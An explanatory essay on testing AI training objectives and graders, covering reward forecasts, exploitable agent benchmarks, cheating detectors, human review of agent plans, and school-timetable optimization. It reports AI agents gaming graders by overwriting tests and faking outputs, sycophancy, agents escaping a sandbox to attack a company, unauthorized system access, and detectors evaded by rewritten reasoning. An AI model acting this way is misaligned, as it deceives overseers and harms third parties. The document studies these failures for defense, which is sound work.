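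Some behavior looks harmless until the situation changes. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every suggestion, including wrong ones in later tests. A reviewer who labeled only wrong answers during training could miss this, because following a correct suggestion gives a correct answer and earns full reward.

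The initial policy must also produce the failure often enough for the reviewer to see it. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of 512, but would occur about five times in 5,040 training attempts. Whether it then spreads depends partly on how long training lasts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied rare but correct actions in a puzzle world. Training compared attempts in groups, and each run learned the rare action either everywhere or not at all. A run had about a 50% chance of learning it when the expected number of groups in which the action won was 35. The experiment used small models and desirable actions, but a rewarded failure could plausibly spread in the same way.

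A reviewer can sometimes produce the failure on purpose instead of waiting for it to occur naturally. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied language models that agree with users' false beliefs. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. The agreeing responses had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This method shows which behavior the reward model scores higher, but not how common the failure will be.

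### Forecasts for language models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar forecast for a large language model. The company samples groups of responses before reinforcement learning begins and measures two things about a behavior, such as unnecessary formatting. One is the share of responses that show it, π. The other is its advantage, g, which is how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. If L is the log-odds of the behavior, log(π/(1 − π)), then during training

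dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π)

The constant κη describes how fast the training recipe learns, and Reflection AI estimated it from one completed run. A behavior spreads if its g is positive and declines if it is negative. The factor π(1 − π) makes rare behaviors spread slowly at first. For the same advantage, a behavior's log-odds rise about 25 times faster at a share of 50% than at 1%.

A version of this equation for the reward predicted the gains across 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based only on the best reward among several samples. Reflection AI reports that the behavior equation also predicted whether a misbehavior would spread or decline under different reward functions, and that the company used these forecasts to change rewards before training.

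### Choosing the best of many samples

Another way to preview optimization is to sample N responses from the initial policy and keep the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N. A larger N corresponds to stronger optimization, and nobody has to train anything. For the robot with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the best of N attempts is a success unless all N fail, so the probabilities are:

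success: 1 − 0.8ᴺ

wrong drawer: 0.8ᴺ − 0.7ᴺ

With four attempts, success rises from 20% to 59% and the wrong drawer from 10% to 17%. With 20 attempts, the wrong drawer falls to 1%. If the wrong drawer scored 0.9 instead, it would be selected 34% of the time with four attempts and 88% with 20. The preview shows the same two patterns as the reweighting rule.

Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N to test their measurements of sycophancy. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average score, and less often on the other prompts. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. But Shapira and colleagues warn that averages can mislead under strong optimization, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can reverse the prediction. Looking at the selected responses for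 several values of N would help catch this.

Other studies have found the same danger in best-of-N. Huang and colleagues selected answers to math problems with an imperfect reward model, and accuracy rose and then fell as N increased. For robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as N grows, selection increasingly favors candidates whose predicted scores are too high, as the optimizer's curse would suggest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) attributes the turning point to how the highest scores among correct answers compare with the highest among incorrect ones, and estimates the risk from scores alone. That estimate needs further study for cases where incorrect answers score higher on average, which are the cases a reviewer would most want to catch.

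Best-of-N can only select behavior that the initial policy already produces. If the chatbot made the clinic's false promise once in 1,000 replies, the promise would appear among 100 samples about 10% of the time and among 1,000 samples 63% of the time. If the chatbot made it once in a million replies, it would almost certainly not appear even among 1,000 samples. Training can reach behavior that is too rare for best-of-N to find, because each update changes which replies the policy is likely to produce next.

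Reflection AI's experience shows why checks have to continue after training starts. It rewarded factual answers on a five-level scale that accounted for how confident they sounded, and its model learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from wording. The company replaced the scale with three levels: correct, declined and wrong. For open-ended conversation, it collects new human ratings of the latest model every two weeks. At first, raters cared most about whether a response covered everything, but as the model improved, they cared more about whether it stayed focused.

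## Can trivial or cheating agents reveal a faulty grader?

Developers also train language models as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites. Each task has an instruction, an environment (usually an isolated virtual computer) and a grader, which is often a set of tests run on what the agent leaves behind. During training, the grader's result is the reward, so the grader is the objective. Benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks for comparing models, use graders in the same way.

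The environment allows too many sequences of actions for anyone to compute the optimum as a solver would, but testers usually know the best possible score in advance because it is a pass. All behaviors that pass are therefore equally optimal. For example, an agent that repairs a faulty program and one that tampers with the tests can both score 1. To expose a faulty grader, testers need to find only one passing behavior that is plainly wrong.

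### Three probes

Suppose a clinic tests an agent that handles booking requests. In one task, a patient asks for an appointment on a day when the clinic is closed. The agent should check the calendar and refuse, but the grader only checks that the booking database has not changed, so an agent that does nothing passes. In another task, the agent must tell a patient the time of an appointment, and the grader searches the reply for "9:30". An agent that lists every time of day passes, while one that correctly answers "half past nine" fails.

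| Probe | Bad result | What it shows | Similar sign in an optimization model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | It passes | The grader does not require the work | The optimum sets everything to zero |
| An agent told to pass by any means | It passes without doing the task | The grader accepts a degenerate solution | The optimum is absurd or unlimited |
| A correct reference solution | It fails | The grader rejects correct work, or the environment is broken | No plan is feasible |

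A grader that correctly fails an idle agent and passes a reference solution may still be faulty, so correct results are weaker evidence than incorrect ones. The grader may pass an agent that does almost nothing, or fail other correct solutions.

### Agents that do nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks. One of them, τ-bench, tests customer service agents for an airline and a shop. Some of its tasks are impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and on these it counts an unchanged database as success. An agent that did nothing passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model, had solved. Printing the entire database raised the pass rates to 9.6% for retail and 40% for airline,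 because some graders only searched the reply for a piece of text.

The correct response to an impossible request leaves the database unchanged, so failing every agent that changes nothing would not fix the grader. It has to check something else, such as whether the agent told the customer which rule applies.

WebArena, which tests agents on websites, marked empty replies as correct when a question had no answer. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without completing any job. OSWorld, which tests computer use, instead scored agents too low because changes to live websites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

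Zhu and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist for benchmark developers, which includes providing an automatic reference solver, investigating surprising results in pilot runs, and reporting the scores of trivial agents. By their assessment, six of the ten benchmarks had a reference solver, but only one reported a trivial baseline, a search engine. τ-bench had a reference solution for its tasks and still gave the idle agent passing scores, so neither probe can replace the other.

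Trivial methods can expose faults in training environments too. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment in which agents diagnose faulty computing jobs. A simple keyword rule got a perfect score on an early version because the task descriptions leaked the answers. After the developers fixed this, the rule scored 0.296 out of 1.

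### Agents told to cheat

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran the cheating probe on 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which agents work at a command line. They asked agents to pass the grader without solving the task as intended, ran more than 40,000 attempts, and had a language model judge whether each cheated. They then attacked the 395 most suspicious tasks again with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. After automated classification and human spot checks, they confirmed that 331 tasks were exploitable, about 18% of the original 1,860.

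They published 3,632 trajectories in which an agent cheated successfully. In 2,243 of these, the agent submitted work that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 1,071, it made up the expected output. Most exploits worked on only one task, so fixing the software that the tasks share would not remove them.

The share of exploitable tasks is uncertain. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, count 323 exploitable tasks, or 16%, from the same number of trajectories. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, count 409, or 22%. The three teams overlap.

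An agent told to cheat may solve the task honestly instead. In the second round of *Terminal Wrench*, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 42% of its attempts, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An honest solution doesn't show whether the grader would have accepted a dishonest one.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that a supposed exploit can be a correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write software patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, without fixing the bugs. Patches passed on 14 of 49 tasks, but on three of these the only passing patches were the correct fix. On the other 11 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference solution. A patch that behaves differently may still be a valid fix. The share falls to 8.2% if it includes only tasks where the difference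 appeared in a case that the bug report described.

An attacker who can read the grader's code has a large advantage. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks a benchmark's code for eight kinds of flaw and then writes a program to exploit them. These programs scored nearly perfectly on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks.

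### Graders that reject correct work

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks involving online services, had a grader that rejected a correct solution because it checked for a different success code. Running a reference solution can catch this kind of fault. But many coding benchmarks take the tests and the reference solution from the same change to a program, so the reference usually passes even if the tests reject every other correct solution.

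Broken tasks turned out to be common in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Some tests enforced details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked too little. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

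A similar audit of SWE-Gym, a training environment, shows that such faults can make the models trained on it worse. According to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), 55% of the tasks examined had a test that rejected correct fixes. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two other benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. It is not yet clear whether the gain would hold at a larger scale.

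Faults also occur outside programming. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share was 13.2% in mathematics, where answers are usually numbers, and 42.2% in safety and alignment.

A reference solution can also help find a grader that is too lenient. Testers can corrupt the solution's output on purpose and see whether it still passes. Rajan tried this on 40 scientific tasks by rescaling results, adding noise or deleting values. Five graders accepted output that was clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted a table with other important values missing.

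### Cheap detection of cheating

Developers can also look for cheating in the records of agents' attempts. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each attempt looked. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest attempts, it caught 82% of the cheating. The detection rate fell to 62% when another model had rewritten the agent's reasoning to remove references to cheating, and to 44% when GPT-5.4 saw only the agent's actions and their results.

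Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, used the same data to train a much smaller detector. A neural network with 14 million parameters turns each trajectory into a list of 128 numbers. Training places two trajectories close together if they match on whether the agent passed, whether it cheated and whether anyone had told it to cheat. A simple classifier then estimates the probability of cheating from those numbers. Training the network took 15 hours on a laptop.

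On 690 trajectories from tasks not used in training, the detector caught 83% of the cheating with 5% false alarms. On a subset of 442, it caught 91%, while GPT-5.4 caught 71%. Belenky and colleagues estimate very roughly that the detector costs a ten-thousandth as much per trajectory as GPT-5.4.

When cheating is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. If 100 of 10,000 attempts involve cheating, the detector would flag 83 of them and 495 honest attempts, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. The detector also depends heavily on what agents write about their own reasoning. It caught only 9% of the cheating when that text was removed, and a version trained without the text caught 23%. In one artificial example, changing a single token raised the estimated probability of cheating from 0.3% to 88%.

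### Repairing a grader

Zhong and colleagues automated grader repair with three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the grader to block the exploit, and a solver attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the system rejects the change, because a grader could otherwise block all cheating by failing every submission. Testing the changed grader only on a reference solution is less reliable. In one experiment that did this, the fixer also blocked a legitimate programming method that the reference didn't use.

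Zeng and colleagues extended the method. They moved the grader to a separate environment that the agent can't alter, then had a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, do the attacking and repairing. The table shows the percentage of attempts by the stronger Claude Opus 5 that succeeded across 102 tasks.

| Type of attempt | Original | Grader separated | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, no help | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
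| Cheating, with hints about published exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Cheating, able to read the grader | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Honest work | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

Without the checks that protect honest solutions, the success rate for honest work fell to 71.2%. Rajan similarly found that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to block known exploits rejected the reference solution. In one experiment, a language-model judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one fix.

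Human repairs can also leave tasks exploitable. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its tasks, but Rajan still found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

AI companies have strong reasons to check their own training environments. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and it discussed them again in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both said their training environments were a source of their agents' misbehavior. Anthropic has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward such behavior, and says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

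### When a search finds nothing

A successful exploit proves that a grader is faulty, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the grader is sound, because another attacker might succeed. When Rajan replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, keeping the tasks, tests and instructions the same, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks found to be exploitable rose from 22.4% to an average of 57.8%.

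The number of attempts matters too. Zhong and colleagues stop when the hacker fails three times in a row, and call the task robust only "against the current hacker". As with learned rewards, a small sample can miss a rare failure that training would later reward. If an exploit works in one attempt out of 50, three attempts have a 94% chance of missing it.

Giving the searcher more information than the trained agent will have can partly make up for this. On one programming task, agents that couldn't see the grader missed an exploit in 49 attempts, while agents with access to its code found it twice. But extra information doesn't help if the searcher is looking for the wrong kind of fault. An agent told to cheat on 61 scientific tasks, with an hour for each, passed none of them, even though the graders for four of them accepted Rajan's spoiled outputs.

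Testers could measure a searcher's skill by planting exploits and counting how many it finds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) already plants exploits to measure how often agents use them, though it can't detect the use of exploits that weren't planted. A searcher that found every planted exploit could still miss an unfamiliar one.

### Harm that the grader ignores

A grader can also fail to check something people care about. Zhu and colleagues note that OSWorld checks only the parts of the computer relevant to each task, so an agent could do unrelated damage and still pass. The clinic's booking agent might make the right appointment but also cancel someone else's. The three probes could easily miss this, because the idle agent and the reference solution cancel nothing, and a cheating agent has no need to. Comparing the whole database before and after each attempt would reveal the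 cancellation.

A goal error in the instruction is harder to find. If the task is the clinic manager's original memo and the grader checks it correctly, all three probes give good results, even though the reference solution includes no long appointments.

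## Can the people affected recognize a bad plan before it is carried out?

A patient who needs 45 minutes with a doctor would immediately notice that the clinic's schedule has no long appointments. People affected by a plan often know things that the memo, the model and the grader all leave out. Asking them to review it also raises the question of who is entitled to reject a plan, which nobody can settle by checking the mathematics.

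### Valid models and legitimate models

A model is valid if it represents the problem well enough for its purpose, and legitimate if the people concerned accept it as a proper basis for the decision. Landry, Banville and Oral (1996) treated legitimacy as a subject of its own in *Model legitimisation in operational research*. *In search of a valid view of model validation for operations research* (1993) had already criticized work on validation for focusing mostly on doing things right and neglecting doing the right things.

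A model can be accurate without being accepted by the people it affects, and vice versa. The clinic's staff might accept the schedule of 160 short appointments because they don't need long ones themselves. Patients might reject an accurate model because nobody consulted them.

Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2017), in *On the rationality of Decision Aiding processes*, use the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's work to sort criticisms of a decision. Critics may dispute its facts, whether it is right, or whether the people behind it are sincere. A doctor who says that long appointments really take an hour is disputing a fact. A patient who says that sick people are owed enough time is disputing what is right, and a receptionist who suspects that the manager only wants more revenue is questioning sincerity. A scheduling expert can settle how long the appointments take, but has no special authority over what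 sick people are owed.

### Boston's school start times

In December 2017, Boston Public Schools announced optimized school start times for the whole city, then withdrew them about two weeks later. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) explain in *From School Buses to Start Times* that many districts spread out their start times to save money, because a bus can serve two schools in one morning only if they start at different times. The three researchers, then at MIT, had already helped Boston redesign its bus routes, which took 50 buses off the road.

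The district then asked for help with the timetable itself. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, lists the aims in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*. Teenagers should start later, because research links early starts to poor health. Young children should not finish so late that they go home in the dark. The plan should also protect special education programs and share early starts more fairly, all without a larger budget.

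The district spent 18 months on consultation and held 17 meetings, according to the Jamaica Plain Gazette. Slides from Boston Public Schools show that the district also surveyed parents, teachers and other staff, who rated 11 start times, from 7:00 to 9:30, on a scale from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like). At one large elementary school, where 76 parents answered, every start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. The district concluded that it could not make everyone happy.

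Such ratings leave out a lot, including how serious each person's objection is. Two parents may both give 7:15 the lowest score, although one would only be annoyed and the other would have to give up a job. Robertson (2020) argues more generally, from a study of San Francisco's school assignment system, that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm.

The final plan changed the start times of 105 of the city's 125 schools. It would raise the share of high school students starting after 8 a.m. from 27% to over 94%. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), officials promised to put the savings back into classrooms but did not say how much the plan would save.

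Boston parents could see exactly what they would lose under the new school start times. The Henderson School would start at 7:15 a.m. instead of 8:30, as WBUR reported in *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). Some schools would start two hours earlier, and some would send children home at 1:30 p.m. City Councilor Michelle Wu's office compiled a spreadsheet of the change at each school.

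Opponents collected more than 5,300 signatures within days, as adamg (2017) reported in *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse*. Parents said that earlier dismissals would mean paying for more after-school care. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, said that the plan would disproportionately harm families of color, according to Metro's *Boston Public Schools Will Not Implement New School Start Times*. In a press report collected by QUEST, a parents' group, one parent is quoted as telling the School Committee, "Your algorithm does not value our kids." Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan on December 22. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) quotes his letter to families, in which he admitted that the disruption was greater than the district had intended.

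### Did the protest expose an error or block a fairer plan?

On one reading, the review worked, because parents found an omitted attribute and a missing constraint. The plan accounted for the district's spending on buses, but Ito does not list the cost of after-school care among the plan's aims. No constraint ruled out a 1:30 dismissal, and Ito writes that the researchers could have added constraints to limit such cases.

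Ito came to favor a different reading. He had co-signed a newspaper article criticizing the city, but the researchers later showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, in a school system where white families make up about 15% of the total. Ito concluded that the plan was better for most people, and that families who would gain from it had probably paid less attention. Chang had made a similar case to a mostly white group of parents, with figures that GBH reported in *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017):

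| Elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | In 2017 | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | Just under half |
| Latino | 27% | Just under half |
| Black | 31% | Just under half |

These figures give some support to both readings. The plan would have nearly closed a 21-percentage-point gap between white and Black students. It would also have made early starts more common in every group, which may help explain why the NAACP opposed a plan meant to be fairer. The photograph also did not show the full range of opposition. According to the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, parents and teachers in Dorchester and in Mattapan, a mostly Black neighborhood, also called the changes disruptive.

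Ito suspects that people were upset partly because an algorithm made the decision. But general hostility to algorithms seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because American parents in a national survey experiment by Johnson and Zhang rated algorithms as fairer than the usual ways of allocating scarce tutoring.

The size of a protest is weak evidence of whether a plan is bad. If the clinic replaced its 160 short appointments with the better schedule of 40 short and 40 long ones, it would remove 120 short appointments and add 40 long ones, so the people who lose could outnumber those who gain by three to one. Bertsimas told K-12 Dive that it is hard to see the big picture when your own children are worse off.

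The content of an objection is more useful. Whether a 1:30 dismissal leaves a child without care is a question of fact, regardless of the race or income of the parent who raises it. An analyst can add a limit on early dismissals, solve the model again and report how the limit affects the plan's other goals. Boston shelved the plan instead, so its experience doesn't show whether parents would have accepted a version without the largest changes.

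### A second attempt in San Francisco

Delarue and Martin, working with Zhen Lian of Yale, tried a different approach in San Francisco. A new state law required later starts for middle and high schools, and the district's schools had as many as 18 different start times. Their paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, says earlier attempts failed because of policy issues, despite state-of-the-art optimization.

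Finding a timetable in Boston took about 30 minutes of computing. In San Francisco, a simpler estimate of bus costs cut this to tens of seconds, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works. The researchers looked for timetables that were good enough rather than the single best one, and narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand. Officials could then tick constraints in a spreadsheet and see the best timetables that remained. They did not have to define all their priorities in advance or wait for the researchers each time they changed their minds.

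In 2021, the district changed the hours of all 133 schools. Each now started at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, and many neighboring elementary schools finished at the same time so that their teachers could attend training. The new hours saved nearly $5.5 million a year in transportation. A 2022 survey, answered by about 27,000 parents and staff, suggests that most of those at elementary schools approved.

San Francisco had some advantages, however. The law ruled out keeping the old timetable, and schools were teaching online because of the pandemic, so families had less of a morning routine to protect. Officials used the spreadsheet, and the survey came after the change, so San Francisco is better evidence for letting decision-makers explore options than for letting parents review them. *Optimization Meets Participation* proposes a similar procedure for drawing school zones, in which stakeholders look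 at possible maps, revise their goals and constraints, and see new maps.

### How often do people catch an AI agent's mistakes?

An AI agent can also show its plan before acting, or ask permission for each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. Neither figure is an error rate. Most commands are harmless, so approving nearly all of them may be correct. Users can also reject a good plan because they have changed their minds.

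Researchers can measure how often people miss errors only if they know where the errors are. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) gave 248 people an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, and the plans for three of the tasks were flawed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the tests provided. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged answers that a web-browsing agent had found, half of which were wrong.

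| Study | What people reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous commands | 13.6% |
| *Plan-Then-Execute* | Flawed plans that they could not edit | 3% to 21% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with a hidden defect | 28%, then 51% after feedback |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Wrong answers from web research | 54% |

A person "caught" a flawed plan if they did not trust it to give a correct result, and "caught" a defect in the code if they fixed it. The rates aren't directly comparable, because some errors are much easier to see than others. In the coding study alone, the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 79% of the cases where they had, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

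None of these experiments tested whether people notice that their own request was wrong, as the clinic manager would have to. Something similar happened in an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, where several of the 12 participants changed what they wanted after seeing partial or complete results, for example by adding dishes to a food order once they saw the menu.

### Approval by habit

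People get worse at reviewing requests as they review more of them. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without errors came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is very uncertain.

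One remedy is to leave routine approvals to software. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands and missed only six that people had caught. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. However, Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People may do better when their own work is at risk. The software also checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A schedule without long appointments is none of these, so someone still has to read the plan.

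### Plans too long to check

Reviewing a plan can be hard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a person who approves an agent's actions has to judge each one as an expert would, while keeping track of the overall plan and everything the agent has already done. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants used an agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent made up an estimate for a child's ticket because it could not find the price, and only three of the participants noticed.

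Shorter summaries can hide the error. In a second study, participants caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

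The third study, the one in the table, added such a list to the agent's full record. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the list, compared with 271 without it. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers whether or not they had the list. Those who missed an error were more confident with the list, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without it. The list showed a check mark wherever the agent had reported success in its record, even if the report was false, and this may have reassured them.

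Checks seem to work better when they target a particular way the plan could fail. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did some extra checking in 65 of 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. In one task, the program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. After seeing their first results, participants checked about as often as before but found and fixed more defects. For the clinic, a useful check would be to count how many of tomorrow's patients need 45 minutes and how many will get it.

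Letting people edit a plan is less dependable. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, editing slightly improved a faulty plan for exchanging currency, but it lowered the average quality of the three flawless plans. Some developers draft the plan with the agent from the start, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) calls co-planning. This may bring out requirements earlier, but it can't catch mistakes the agent makes after the plan is final. One plan for a trip to Japan was correct, yet the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of these trips turned out right when the assistant worked alone, compared with 22% to 23% when users reviewed each step. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so current agents would make fewer such mistakes.

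### Harm to people who are not asked

Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, described a harder case in her 2024 talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. A user asks an agent to book a table at a full restaurant. The agent hacks the booking system and replaces another diner's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and approves.

The user might have objected if the agent had disclosed the change. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organizing the review around how the user expects the agent to do the task, because users otherwise have to trust the agent's report or search through the record. A list of every booking the agent altered would help, much as Wu's spreadsheet showed Boston parents what would change at each school.

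But a selfish user might approve anyway, and the diner who lost the table has no say. For a decision as large as a city's school timetable, officials can publish the plan and hear objections. That is impractical for the thousands of small actions that agents take each day, so a fixed rule against changing other people's bookings would protect the diner better than asking the user for approval.

Training an AI system on human judgments can make errors in those judgments more damaging. Dragan mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a system on people's ratings of its work, using a task where they could also measure its true performance. The ratings improved while the performance got worse, because the system's mistakes became harder for people to see. An agent rewarded whenever a user approves its plan could likewise learn to write plans whose faults are hard to see. Developers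 can reduce this risk by keeping some reviewers' verdicts out of training and by planting errors in plans to measure how many those reviewers miss.

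## Does a trained agent do what the optimum of its objective predicts?

Unlike a solver, training does not guarantee the optimum. An agent that earns a point for each patient seen might still book some long appointments because training stopped early or began with imitating older schedules. The agent might also learn a goal that differs from its reward. It may therefore behave better or worse than the optimum suggests.

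### Faults that appear only in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens as agents get better at pursuing a flawed reward. They built four environments and varied the size of the agent's neural network, its training time, how finely it could control its actions and the noise in its observations. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. Sometimes, past a certain level of capability, the agents switched to a different kind of behavior and the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues called these switches phase transitions and warned that they make AI systems harder to monitor.

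A sudden switch does not require a sudden gain in ability. Suppose the clinic's booking agent earns a point whenever the grader finds a confirmed appointment in the database. It can phone the patient and agree on a time, or it can forge a confirmation. Each ability improves gradually from one version to the next:

| Version | Honest attempts that pass | Forgeries that pass | What earns more | Patients really booked |
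|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | Honest work | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | Honest work | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 70% | Forgery | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | Neither | Anything from 0% to 100% |

If each version does whatever earns more reward, the true result improves and then collapses. Trials of the first two versions would not reveal the later collapse. For version 4, the reward no longer favors either behavior, so the agent's choice depends on what else it learned in training.

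More capable agents can also do things testers assumed were impossible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. A reviewer who assumed the agents would stay offline would have examined the wrong feasible set.

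However, recent tests do not show that cheating simply rises with capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills and did not prompt any model to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, across 475 runs each. These rates are lower bounds, because the language model AISI used to find cheating may have missed some. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's conclusion that training techniques, including alignment training, and "not just raw capability" substantially affect cheating.

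This is compatible with Rajan's newer attacker finding more exploits than the older one, because Rajan had told both to look for them.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still competently reached the end of the level but missed the coin.

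This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward function is not at fault, since the best policy is to collect the coin wherever it is. But running to the right earned just as much on the training levels. A search for near-optimal alternatives would not have exposed the problem, because the two policies behave identically on all of those levels.

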